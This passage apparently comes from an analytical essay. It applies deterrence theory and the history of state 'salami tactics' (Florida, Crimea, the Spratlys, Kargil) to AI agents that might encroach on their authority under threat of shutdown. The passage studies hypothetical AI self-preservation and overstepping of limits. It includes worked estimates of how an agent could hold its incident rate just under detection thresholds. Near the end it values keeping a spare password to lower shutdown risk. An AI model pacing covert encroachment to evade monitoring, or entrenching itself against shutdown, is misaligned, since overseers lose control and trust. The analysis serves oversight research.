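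Evidence that sometimes proves guilt can also encourage attacks. In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but the snippet appears in only a quarter of their attacks. When it is missing, an apparent attack now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often in those cases. North Korea's probability of attacking rises from 1/4 to 1/3. A company could have the same problem if it monitored an agent's written reasoning, sometimes found an open statement of intent, and then treated the absence of such a statement as evidence of innocence.

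Adding a harsher weapon to the defender's options never weakens deterrence in this model, but adding a milder one can, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose it where it would otherwise have used the strong one. In Maass's model, by contrast, a sanction that was easy to impose made retaliation worthwhile. The results differ because this model assumes that retaliation is already credible. A milder sanction could therefore make small breaches safer for an AI system if people would otherwise have shut it down over them, but if they would never have done so, there is no real threat for it to replace.

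A defender can do better by committing in advance to punish some suspected attacks but not all. In one of the paper's examples, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time after either middling or strong evidence, and the attacker always attacks. A committed defender ignores middling evidence and retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence, which deters the attacker when an attack would gain it little. (The paper prints the new attack probability as 1/4, but its numbers imply 1/2 for an attacker with an opportunity.) In an article for a general audience, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommended retaliating aggressively when the information is good and accepting that a country cannot answer every cyberattack.

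That advice could leave room for salami tactics, but the model doesn't include a choice between small and large attacks. Baliga and colleagues leave open whether a defender would try to deter only the largest attacks and allow constant low-level intrusions.

### Error as the other suspect

With AI agents, logs may show who made a change but leave the reason unclear. Victims of cyberattacks have a similar problem. According to the University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?*, investigators can often trace an attack to a region, but have a much harder time telling whether the hackers were working for their government or for themselves. The article describes a model from *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) of when a victim should tolerate an attack. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the ‘Attribution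 Problem’*, argues that deterrence takes more than knowing who attacked, and that the extra time and knowledge needed discourage states from relying on punishment.

In the imperfect-attribution model, an honest agent's error is closest to a false alarm. Something did happen, but nobody chose to encroach. The result about false alarms therefore implies that making honest agents more reliable also makes encroaching agents easier to deter. Suppose honest agents exceed their authority in 2 per cent of tasks and an encroaching agent does so in 4 per cent, half the time by mistake. One incident doubles the odds that the agent is encroaching. If better engineering cut the error rate to 0.5 per cent and deliberate incidents continued at the same rate, the totals would be 0.5 and 2.5 per cent, and one incident would multiply the odds by five.

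### Four incidents and forty

At the original rates of 2 and 4 per cent, a company that begins with a 5 per cent suspicion that its agent is encroaching should raise it to about 9.5 per cent after one incident in one task. That would hardly justify switching off the billing system.

Now suppose that the company looks at 100 tasks and finds four incidents. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this record is for an encroaching agent and for an honest one:

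(0.04/0.02)⁴ × (0.96/0.98)⁹⁶ ≈ 2.2.

The first factor comes from the four incidents and the second from the 96 tasks without one. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 2.2 gives odds of 0.116, or a probability of about 10 per cent that the agent is encroaching. Four incidents is the number the company should expect from an encroaching agent, but an honest agent would have four or more about 14 per cent of the time.

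With 40 incidents in 1,000 tasks, the rate is the same, but the likelihood ratio is about 2,800 (the unrounded value of 2.2, raised to the tenth power). Suspicion rises above 99 per cent. An honest agent would average 20 incidents and would very rarely reach 40. Each act may be as deniable as before, but the agent can no longer plausibly explain the whole record as bad luck.

### What could spoil the calculation

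The calculation treats the tasks as independent, but software errors often repeat. If the 1,000 tasks were 100 batches of ten nearly identical tasks, an error in one task would appear in the whole batch. The 40 incidents would then amount to four independent ones, and suspicion would return to 10 per cent.

The company also has to know the honest error rate. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this work is so difficult that honest agents would make errors in 4 per cent of tasks. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 10, however long the record. Forty incidents in 1,000 tasks would raise suspicion only to about 34 per cent. More data of the same kind would not help, but testing a trusted agent on the same work might.

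Companies also replace models. If a new model arrived every 100 tasks and the company started a new record each time, its suspicion would typically never rise far above 10 per cent. The company could keep the old record if it had reason to think the new model had inherited the old one's tendencies. If it ran many copies of the same model, it could pool their records and gather evidence quickly.

Splitting the record among firms has a similar effect to replacing the model. If ten firms each saw four incidents in 100 tasks, each would have a 10 per cent suspicion, although their combined records would justify 99 per cent. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) describes a related problem in court. A defendant has an 80 per cent chance of being guilty of each of two independent offences. A court that needs 90 per cent certainty on a specific charge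 acquits him of both, although the chance that he committed at least one is 96 per cent.

Pooling also changes how people behave. In the model by Pei and Strulovici, an offender can commit two crimes, each with its own witness, and retaliation hurts witnesses more if the court does not convict. When the court judges the probability that the offender committed at least one crime, he avoids committing both but may be more likely to commit one. Each witness hesitates to speak unless they expect the other to speak too, which makes their testimony less informative. Firms might hesitate to report incidents for the same reason, unless a rule required them to.

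### An agent that adapts to the test

An encroaching agent that understood the calculation could lower its rate of incidents. The table shows how long the company would take to become 99 per cent sure that the agent was encroaching, assuming that the agent's record is average and that the company tests for the agent's true rate. "Extra" incidents are those above an honest agent's 2 per cent.

| Agent's incident rate | Extra incidents per 1,000 tasks | Tasks until 99% suspicion | Extra incidents by then |
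|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 950 | 19 |
| 3% | 10 | 3,400 | 34 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 12,700 | 64 |
| 2.1% | 1 | 300,000 | 300 |

Halving the extra incidents halves the agent's gain per task but cuts the evidence in each task to roughly a quarter, so a patient agent gains more in total before the company is sure. These gains come slowly. At 2.1 per cent the agent gains a twentieth as much per task as at 4 per cent. The benefit of patience therefore depends on how long the agent has. If the company replaces the agent after 3,000 tasks, a rate of 2.5 per cent will have gained it only about 15 extra incidents, although it will probably never have faced strong suspicion.

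Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed*, studied how a legal system should treat repeated offences that might be accidents, such as leaving income off a tax return. A fixed allowance above the honest rate does not work, because a cheat can stay inside it forever. With no allowance, the authorities would go on punishing honest people forever, simply because their records sometimes drift above average. Rubinstein's solution was to punish an offence only if the person's past rate is above

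α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t),

where α is the honest rate, t is the number of past occasions and k is any number above 1. The allowance shrinks as the record grows, but slowly enough that an honest person eventually stops being at risk. For an honest rate of 2 per cent and k = 1.1, the limits are:

| Past tasks | Highest tolerated rate | Extra incidents tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6% | 2.6 |
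| 1,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 31 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 103 |

Under this rule, the company would tolerate four incidents in 100 tasks but not 40 in 1,000. An agent could still encroach by staying just under the limit, but ten times as many tasks would allow it only three or four times as many extra incidents. Over 100,000 tasks it could cause about 103 extra incidents, compared with 2,000 at a steady incident rate of 4 per cent.

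Rubinstein assumes that both sides care only about their long-run average and that the authorities know the honest rate. An agent that needed only one valuable password would not care about its average. Counting incidents also treats trivial and valuable ones alike. A very capable agent might make no honest mistakes, so it could use the whole 2 per cent for deliberate encroachment and have the same record as an honest but clumsier agent. The company would need to lower its estimate of the honest rate as agents improved.

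### The cost of punishing honest mistakes

Punishing every incident would remove the need to judge intent, but it would give agents little reason to behave honestly. Over 100 tasks, an honest agent has an 87 per cent chance of at least one incident and an encroaching agent has a 98 per cent chance, so honesty would reduce the risk of punishment by only 11 percentage points. If the company instead punished only agents with 30 or more incidents in 1,000 tasks, it would punish about 2 per cent of honest agents and 96 per cent of encroaching ones, a difference of about 94 points. This fits the standard economic theory of law enforcement, in which convicting the innocent damages deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012).

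Punishing innocent agents also directly hurts the companies that use them. Suppose companies use 1,000 agents, of which 50 are encroaching, and shut down any agent with four or more incidents in 100 tasks. They would shut down about 134 honest agents and 29 encroaching ones. If each shutdown meant weeks without invoices, the companies would probably soon abandon the policy.

One way to deal with uncertain blame is to make penalties milder when the evidence is weaker. Teichman (2018) describes a framework in which courts give the full penalty when guilt is highly certain and a reduced one when it is less certain. Similarly, a company could restrict an AI agent's access if there were a 10 per cent chance that it had misbehaved, and switch it off only if the chance were 99 per cent.

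### When intent matters less

Even 99 per cent suspicion in the example would show only that the agent's incidents follow the higher rate, which a careless agent might share with a scheming one. The direction of the incidents could help tell them apart, since honest mistakes should sometimes reduce an agent's access rather than increase it. But this test can mislead, because a mistake that locks an agent out makes its job fail, so someone fixes it, while a mistake that widens its permissions lets the job run and may go unnoticed for months.

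The company can respond to many small violations without deciding whether the agent made a mistake or schemed. In either case, it should cancel the old password and restore the narrower permissions. These repairs need much less evidence than punishment, because an honest agent loses only access it should not have had.

A company that relies on repair still has some need to judge intent. Closing one gap may be enough after an honest error, but an agent that wanted the access might look for another route, so the company would have to search more widely. Undoing an agent's gains without punishing it may also fail to deter, as the worked example of Maass's model showed. Some repairs might also be punishments. A company might regard retraining as fixing a fault, but an agent that wanted to keep its current aims would have as much reason to avoid retraining as to avoid being switched off.

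## What case histories and statistics show about rival states

If the danger of a ruinous war pushes rivals into small encroachments, the history of nuclear-armed states should contain signs of it. Researchers have looked for these signs by studying single episodes closely and by comparing thousands of pairs of states. States may often expand by small steps for reasons other than the danger of a larger war, so researchers using either method have to distinguish the pattern from its cause.

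### Florida, one district at a time

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass tested his model on two cases 200 years apart. In each, he looked for the conditions that favour a challenger in the model, such as heavy losses for a defender that retaliates.

In the early 1800s, Spain ruled Florida, including much of the Gulf coast through which American farmers shipped their goods. In 1810 President Madison sent one man, William Wykoff, to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1812 another of his agents gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town and an island. When Britain protested, Madison disowned the agent but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots return the land. Mobile surrendered to the Americans without a fight in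 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, whose orders were to deal with the Seminoles, seized all but one of the remaining Spanish forts. President Monroe said Jackson had gone too far. Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida to the United States in 1819.

Spain could hardly have fought back. It had recently been through a civil war, and much of its American empire was in revolt, so it might have lost the rest in a war over Florida. John Quincy Adams, who negotiated for the United States, added to the pressure by threatening to recognise the rebel republics. The seizures also demanded little of the United States, because local rebels and frontier militias carried out most of them. American leaders blamed them on renegades or justified them as self-defence, and offered Spain a firm border with Mexico as reassurance. In the treaty of 1819 the United States renounced any claim to Texas, but six years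 later Adams, by then president, told his minister in Mexico to ask about moving the border.

No sanctions followed. Spain had hoped for help from the other European powers, but in 1818 they agreed to refuse it military aid. The United States took on up to $5 million of private claims against Spain and kept Florida.

The case shows that salami tactics do not require nuclear weapons, since Spain held back because it expected to lose too much by retaliating. It differs from Snyder's paradox because the fear was one-sided. In the Cold War, both superpowers expected a nuclear war to destroy them, but in 1818 only Spain risked losing an empire.

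### Georgia and Crimea

Maass's second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. For years Russia had handed out passports in South Ossetia, a separatist region of Georgia, and paid part of the local budget. In August 2008 Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, responded to separatist attacks with an assault on the region. Russia used the assault as its reason to invade and detached South Ossetia and a second region, Abkhazia, within five days. Its troops later moved border fences further into Georgia at night. President Bush condemned the invasion, flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else.

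In February 2014 soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized the parliament, airports and military bases in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula with a large Russian naval base, and set up checkpoints on the roads to the mainland. Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops, and admitted only later that Russian servicemen had backed them. Ukraine's interim government told its forces not to resist. A speaker quoted in the Army War College's *Defining and deterring faits accomplis* said Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles of territory, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

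This time the other members of the G8, a club of large economies, suspended Russia, and the United States and the European Union imposed diplomatic and economic sanctions. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Maass thinks Putin expected some punishment but a milder one, since the fall in oil prices that made the sanctions more damaging came later. But Putin secured the naval base, obstructed Ukraine's path into NATO and saw his approval rating rise by about 20 points. In Maass's model, a penalty that is smaller than the gain and unlikely to reverse it does not deter a challenger, even one who expects it.

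It is hard to tell how much nuclear weapons contributed to American restraint. Robert Gates, the defence secretary in 2008, said that the United States had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change. His remark sounds like caution about nuclear war. But the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Georgia or Ukraine, and Maass classes both places as peripheral to its interests. It might have stayed out even if Russia had been a large conventional power without nuclear weapons.

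Maass also chose Florida and Russia because they closely fitted the conditions of his model. The two cases illustrate well how those conditions work, but they cannot show how often states behave this way, and they leave out governments that considered a small seizure and decided against it. The Russian campaign was also not entirely planned. The fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, seems to have surprised Putin, who would probably have preferred to keep a friendly government in Kyiv and leave Crimea as part of Ukraine.

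In February 2022 Russia gave up small steps and invaded Ukraine on several fronts, sending columns toward the capital. A state that has profited from salami tactics will not necessarily stick to them. The United States and its allies sent Ukraine weapons and imposed much heavier sanctions, but they still did not fight Russia themselves. The invasion was enormous for Ukraine but stayed below the threshold of a direct war between nuclear powers. The threat of such a war may therefore fail to deter aggression much larger than salami tactics.

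### Islands built on reefs

China's construction in the Spratly Islands is a standard example of the gray zone. The Spratlys are a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several governments claim. From late 2013, Chinese dredgers piled sand onto seven reefs. China then built harbours, radar stations and three long runways on the new land. In 2015 President Xi Jinping said China did not intend to militarise the islands. An international tribunal rejected the legal basis of China's wider claims in 2016, and China ignored the ruling.

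The case has most of the features that make salami tactics attractive. Satellites photographed the dredging week by week, but dredging is not an attack, and any government that wanted to stop it would have had to fire the first shot. Once an island existed, nobody could remove it without a battle. Xi's assurance gave other governments a reason to wait. The United States sent warships past the islands to show that it rejected China's claims. These patrols challenged the legal effect of the construction but did not remove the runways.

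Maass mentions the Spratlys only briefly, as an example of how patrols and building projects can change daily realities without conquest or negotiation. A remote reef is easy to take quietly, but Maass cautions that accidental clashes may be more likely at sea and in space than on land, because states show their influence there by patrolling and few physical barriers keep the patrols apart.

Nuclear weapons may well have discouraged the United States from doing more. But Vietnam and the Philippines, which also claim parts of the Spratlys, have no nuclear weapons, and their navies are far weaker than China's, so they would have had trouble stopping the dredgers in any case.

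### Kargil and the fighting of 2025

India and Pakistan provide a more direct test because both have nuclear weapons and have kept fighting. In the spring of 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers and militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and more than 1,000 people died in the fighting, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line.

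Scholars disagree about why India held back, and *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) presents two explanations. Kapur relied on V. P. Malik, the army chief at the time, who said that India's political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Ganguly found it implausible that world opinion could have restrained the government, because the Indian public was angry, an election was approaching, and the government had shown few qualms about using force. He concluded that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main reason, though he conceded that no public statement proved this.

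Neither argument is conclusive. Malik was there, but a government would rather say that it wanted international approval than that it feared its neighbour's weapons. Ganguly argued by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his having considered every alternative. The two motives also overlap. A war between countries that had just tested nuclear weapons alarmed foreign governments, and India could please them by keeping it small. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

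Why Pakistan attacked depends on what it expected, so even a complete answer about India would not explain the attack. Pakistan's generals could have correctly expected India to show restraint but wrongly assumed that nuclear fear would be the reason. Kapur cited Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, who said that Pakistan's nuclear capability deterred war because a conventional war could turn nuclear. Bailo and Goldsmith object that believing India would be afraid to attack is different from believing Pakistan could attack safely. Bhutto was also out of office during the Kargil War.

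Some scholars are more confident that the paradox explains events in South Asia. One of them, in an article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, also argues that fear can teach leaders caution. President Pervez Musharraf may have moderated his policy towards India after the crisis of 2002 made him fear nuclear war, much as Khrushchev did forty years earlier. If this is right, a nuclear balance may encourage small acts of aggression most before leaders have experienced how dangerous they are.

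The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 complicates this account. In April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries then fought with aircraft, drones and missiles and struck each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May.

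Both countries had larger arsenals than in 1999, yet India went much further. If fear of Pakistan's weapons explained India's restraint at Kargil, that fear either weakened or mattered less once India had missiles and drones that let it strike without sending soldiers across the line. An advocate of the paradox could reply that neither side launched a ground invasion and that the fighting lasted only four days. But almost any outcome short of nuclear war fits some version of the theory, because Indian restraint can be attributed to fear of escalation and Indian attacks to a belief that nuclear stability made a limited conflict safe.

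### Counting land grabs

Since the First World War, states have taken about nine pieces of territory by fait accompli for every one they gained by coercive threat. Maass reports this as the main result from data that the political scientist Dan Altman collected on attempts to take territory. Altman's research note *By fait accompli, not coercion* counts 112 successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016. At nine to one, threats would have made states hand over territory in only about a dozen cases.

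The ratio compares only gains, so it doesn't show which method is more likely to work. A private threat that produced a quiet concession might also have gone uncounted. A land grab is not necessarily a salami tactic in Maass's sense, since a state may take one border post and want nothing more. Still, the difference is large, and it is hard to think of a counting error that would reverse it.

Altman (2015) also reports, in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning an island awkwardly placed between two states or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. He argues that such places make faits accomplis more likely because they let a challenger gain something without provoking war. The unclear threshold matters here at least as much as the severity of the punishment behind it, since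 a challenger can exploit an ambiguous border even against a defender with no catastrophic weapon.

Dan Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's announcement of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), challengers before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. This is roughly the change one would expect from the stability–instability paradox after the arrival of nuclear weapons.

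But much else changed after 1945, and only a handful of states have ever had nuclear weapons. Most of these disputes cannot have been between two nuclear powers, so whatever made small seizures more common must have affected other states too. Altman also traces many land grabs to national image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, none of which appears in the models as a reason to take small steps. Some challengers badly misjudged their victims, and their limited seizures set off many of the wars since 1945.

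### Comparing states with and without the bomb

Researchers test the paradox by checking whether nuclear weapons make low-level conflict more common. They usually treat each pair of states in each year as one observation and record whether the two had a "militarized dispute", which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states worldwide and found that disputes and wars were more likely where only one state had nuclear weapons. Where both did, war was much less likely, but the states took more risks in lower-intensity disputes. He concluded that this pattern supported the stability–instability paradox.

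In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller then disputed the estimate that two nuclear states are 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. They reproduced the published results with the original data and code, but found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons by a factor of several million. With methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference in either war or low-level conflict.

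The result on low-level conflict depends on how often the states clashed before they had nuclear weapons. Suppose two neighbours had ten clashes in the decade before they built the bomb and ten in the decade after. They would look very violent next to other pairs of states, most of which never clash, and a simple comparison would attribute the difference to the bomb. When Bell and Miller accounted for earlier conflict, the apparent effect of both states having nuclear weapons largely disappeared.

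Bell and Miller did not find a significant difference, but this does not show that there is none. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and few of those pairs have fought, so a study could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. Bell and Miller did show that the earlier evidence for the paradox was weak.

Bell and Miller also found that nuclear-armed states have more low-level disputes with states that lack nuclear weapons. The extra disputes were mostly with states that the nuclear power had not fought before, which did not fit the idea that nuclear weapons protect weak states when they provoke stronger ones. Bell and Miller suggest that countries take on wider interests after they acquire the bomb.

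Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed the data behind this finding and found that the emboldening effect became much less reliable when two of Bell and Miller's choices were changed. They had included every pair of states, however unlikely the two were to fight, and had pooled all the pairs in one regression without allowing enough for how much they differ. The finding that other states are less likely to start a military dispute with a nuclear-armed country held up well. Suh was testing whether nuclear weapons make their owner more aggressive in general, so the reanalysis does not restore support for the paradox between two nuclear powers, but it does show how easily results in this field change with the method.

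### Measuring stability itself

Snyder's claim was about stable nuclear balances, and two nuclear-armed states don't always have one. Kroenig and Trager therefore compared stable nuclear-armed pairs with unstable ones. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland by missile, bomber or submarine, and unstable otherwise. Their data cover 1950 to 1992 and contain 624 pair-years, about half of them stable.

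Disputes occurred in 10 per cent of the stable pair-years and 4 per cent of the unstable ones. After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and military strength, Kroenig and Trager estimated that moving from an unstable to a stable balance raised the probability of a dispute by about 950 per cent. For a pair that is average in other respects, that is a rise from about 0.05 per cent a year to about 0.5 per cent. Both probabilities are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a stable pair runs from almost zero to 3.4 per cent, and the whole dataset contains only 46 disputes.

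Conflict might cause stability, because rivals that expect trouble may build secure nuclear forces. To check for this, Kroenig and Trager estimated how likely each pair of states was to achieve a stable balance, given their national power, and included that estimate in the analysis. They also removed the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan pairs, in which each side built its forces largely in response to the other. Stable pairs still had more disputes in both tests.

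These are reasonable checks, though neither can exclude every other cause. A state that has built long-range missiles seldom gives them up, so a pair's stable years mostly come after its unstable ones. Anything else that changed as the two states grew richer and more active abroad would tend to change at the same time as the nuclear balance. The measure is also crude, because a state with a few vulnerable missiles could deliver a weapon in theory but might lose them all in a first strike. Kroenig and Trager also tried a stricter measure, under which a pair is unstable if one side owns at least three-quarters of the warheads, and found a similar result.

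This is the most direct statistical support for Snyder's version of the paradox, but it comes from a single working paper based on few disputes, and the data stop just after India and Pakistan became a nuclear pair.

### The wrong countries to compare

Bailo and Goldsmith argue that the deeper problem with most of these studies is their choice of comparison. Studies that pool every pair of states use pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, or Botswana and Costa Rica, to estimate what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. Historical studies make the opposite mistake by concentrating on the two rivalries that made people believe in the paradox, those between the superpowers and between India and Pakistan.

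The figures for 1954 to 2010 show an uneven record. The conflict score combines the level of hostility with the number of deaths, and a score of zero means there was no dispute that year.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan, once both had them | 1 | 3.54 |
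| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 1 | 1.00 |
| France and Britain | 1 | 0.00 |

Nuclear-armed pairs have conflict scores 25 times higher than pairs without nuclear weapons, but this is weaker support for the paradox than it seems, because the nuclear average mainly reflects a few bitter rivalries. Of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs, 25 had no conflict at all. When each pair's average is multiplied by its number of years, the five most hostile pairs account for roughly 85 per cent of the total. Rivalry is also one of the main reasons countries build nuclear weapons.

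The best comparison for India and Pakistan would be the same two countries without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith tried to construct this comparison with a technique called synthetic control. Suppose a pair of rivals had a steady conflict score of 3 before both got nuclear weapons. No non-nuclear pair had the same score, but one had a score of 4 and another had a score of 0. A blend of three-quarters of the first and one-quarter of the second scores 3, so it can stand in for the rivals. The researcher then tracks the same blend after the rivals get nuclear weapons. If the blend stays at 3 while the rivals' score rises to 5, the estimated effect of nuclear weapons is an increase of 2.

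A computer chooses the blend from a pool of candidate pairs to resemble the real pair as closely as possible in the earlier years. Bailo and Goldsmith used pools of 17 to 27 pairs with similar histories of conflict and matched them on 21 characteristics, including trade, military strength, alliances and years since the last dispute. Three nuclear rivalries had enough earlier data for the method.

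| Rivals | Both nuclear from | Main parts of the blend | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Clearly above the blend |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | Close to the blend |
| North Korea and United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Below the blend |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and even that result should be read with caution. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of the blend used for comparison, signed a peace treaty in 1979, so they may be too peaceful a comparison for the 1990s. An insurgency had also broken out in Indian-administered Kashmir shortly before 1990, and it had local causes as well as Pakistani support. The fighting did not become deadlier after 1990, since the wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than Kargil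 did. But the years around those earlier wars were quieter, which lowered the five-year average that Bailo and Goldsmith used. Conflict became more regular after 1990, which is perhaps closer to salami tactics than one large war would be.

The two cases that don't fit also have weaknesses. China and India became a nuclear pair in 1988, but the Indian prime minister's visit to Beijing that year largely calmed their border dispute, and the data end in 2010, before the confrontations of 2017 and 2020. The data cover only four years after North Korea's first nuclear test, and it is unclear whether the country could have put a warhead on a missile before 2013.

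Bailo and Goldsmith also considered whether the paradox might hold only under certain conditions. They inferred from Powell's model that it should appear when one state is weaker but cares more about the dispute, because the weaker state can use the danger of nuclear war to make up for its smaller army. They put Pakistan and North Korea in that position, but only Pakistan behaved as expected. China and India both cared relatively little about their border, so the theory did not predict more conflict between them. Their case therefore does not count against the theory, though North Korea's still does. In a separate article, Goldsmith called the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

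### Fighting through others

The way conflict was measured may partly explain these weak results. In 2010 a submarine, almost certainly North Korean, sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 of its crew. Bailo and Goldsmith could count the incident only as a minor dispute between North Korea and the United States, because the dead were South Koreans. Yet a deniable attack on a superpower's ally is close to what the paradox predicts.

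Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. They added a measure of it to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Rivals afraid to fight each other may instead be sponsoring other people's wars, which a count of direct clashes would miss.

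The tendency of nuclear rivals to back opposite sides in civil wars is some of the better evidence for the paradox, but it has an obvious rival explanation. The United States, the Soviet Union and China had clients in many countries, and large powers with worldwide interests would probably have backed opposite sides even without nuclear weapons, as Rome and Parthia did in Armenia. To show that nuclear weapons made the difference, one would have to compare nuclear rivals with non-nuclear rivals of similar reach, and there have been hardly any such non-nuclear rivals since 1945.

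### Common tactics with an uncertain cause

Small seizures are common, and a challenger is more likely to get away with one when the defender would lose too much by responding. This was true in Florida, Crimea and the Spratlys, but for different reasons. In Florida the defender's empire was collapsing, Crimea was of minor interest to a nuclear power, and in the Spratlys the defender would have had to fire first. Nuclear danger can add to a defender's reluctance without being its main cause.

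The stability–instability paradox claims that small aggression increases because total war has become less likely. To show this, a researcher would need rivals whose nuclear balance became stable while little else about them changed. A few historical cases roughly meet this condition, and the evidence from them is mixed. Stable pairs had more disputes than unstable ones between 1950 and 1992, India and Pakistan clashed more regularly after 1990, and nuclear rivals seem more inclined to fight through proxies. But violence did not increase between China and India after 1988, or between North Korea and the United States after 2006.

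The record of states gives good reason to expect encroachment wherever punishing it would badly hurt the punisher. It is much weaker evidence that a more severe shutdown threat would itself make AI systems encroach more than a milder one would.

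## The argument that shutdown threats would push AI toward small encroachments

States and AI systems differ too much for the historical record to settle what an AI system would do under threat of shutdown. The claim about AI has to rest on an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system has aims that a shutdown would frustrate and that more access, resources or influence would serve.
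2. The system understands the threat and knows roughly what would trigger it.
3. The threat makes open revolt a bad bet.
4. Shutdown would hurt people so much that they would not order it over a small encroachment.
5. People have no milder response that reliably reverses small encroachments or makes them unprofitable.
6. The gains from small encroachments last and add up.

If all six premises hold, the system does better by encroaching in small steps than by revolting or staying within its authority. But this would also be true of a system that would have encroached anyway. Showing that the threat pushes a system toward encroachment also requires evidence that the system would encroach less without it.

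### How the threshold for shutdown can drift

In Maass's model, a defender accepts a loss when r > v(i + x). Here r is the harm shutdown would do to the people who depend on an AI system, v is the chance that shutdown would restore their control, and i + x is the sum of their present and feared losses. Shutdown is therefore worthwhile only when those losses exceed r/v.

The billing agent from the earlier example might cost the company 20 to switch off in its first months, with a 90 per cent chance of restoring the company's full control. Shutdown is then worthwhile if present and feared losses exceed about 22. Some years later, the agent also runs refunds and payroll, and nobody is sure which scripts and accounts still act on its behalf. Shutdown would now cost 100 and have only a 50 per cent chance of restoring control, so it is worthwhile only if losses exceed 200.

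| Stage (invented values) | r | v | Losses above which shutdown pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends invoices | 20 | 0.9 | 22 |
| It also handles refunds | 40 | 0.8 | 50 |
| It also handles payroll | 70 | 0.65 | 108 |
| The staff who knew the old system have left | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |

The company would shut the agent down over a loss of 60 in the first two stages but do nothing in the last two. It came to tolerate more without deciding to, because it handed over more work, and that raises r whether or not the agent has ever exceeded its authority.

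The company's fears should grow over the same years, because an agent with access to payroll can do more damage than one that only sends invoices. If present and feared losses rose from 30 to 250, shutting the agent down would be worthwhile at the end as well as at the beginning. The drift protects the agent only if the company's dependence on it grows faster than the company's fears, which is most likely when the agent has a clean record.

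The value of r also depends on what people could use instead. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that software companies routinely retire old versions of their products. An AI company has a strong incentive to replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent if it can get one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. If another model could take over the billing scripts in an afternoon, the company would hardly hesitate. People would have much more reason to hesitate if the available substitutes had the same flaw, or if a firm's work had come to depend so closely on one system that no other could replace it.

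The relevant r is that of whoever decides whether to shut the agent down. A company that ignored its customers' losses from a shutdown would switch off its agent more readily than the customers would like.

### What a small step is worth to an AI system

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that earns a reward in every period until people shut it down. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) The chance of shutdown in each period is p. The system also has a discount factor γ, so it values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now. If the reward is 1, the system expects a total of

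1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 per cent, the expected total is about 50.3. Saklakov's model does not include small encroachments, but its formula can be used to value one. If keeping a spare password made the system slightly harder to remove, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.9 per cent per period, the expected total would rise by about 2.6, or 5 per cent.

| Discount factor | Expected total at 1% risk | At 0.9% risk | Gain |
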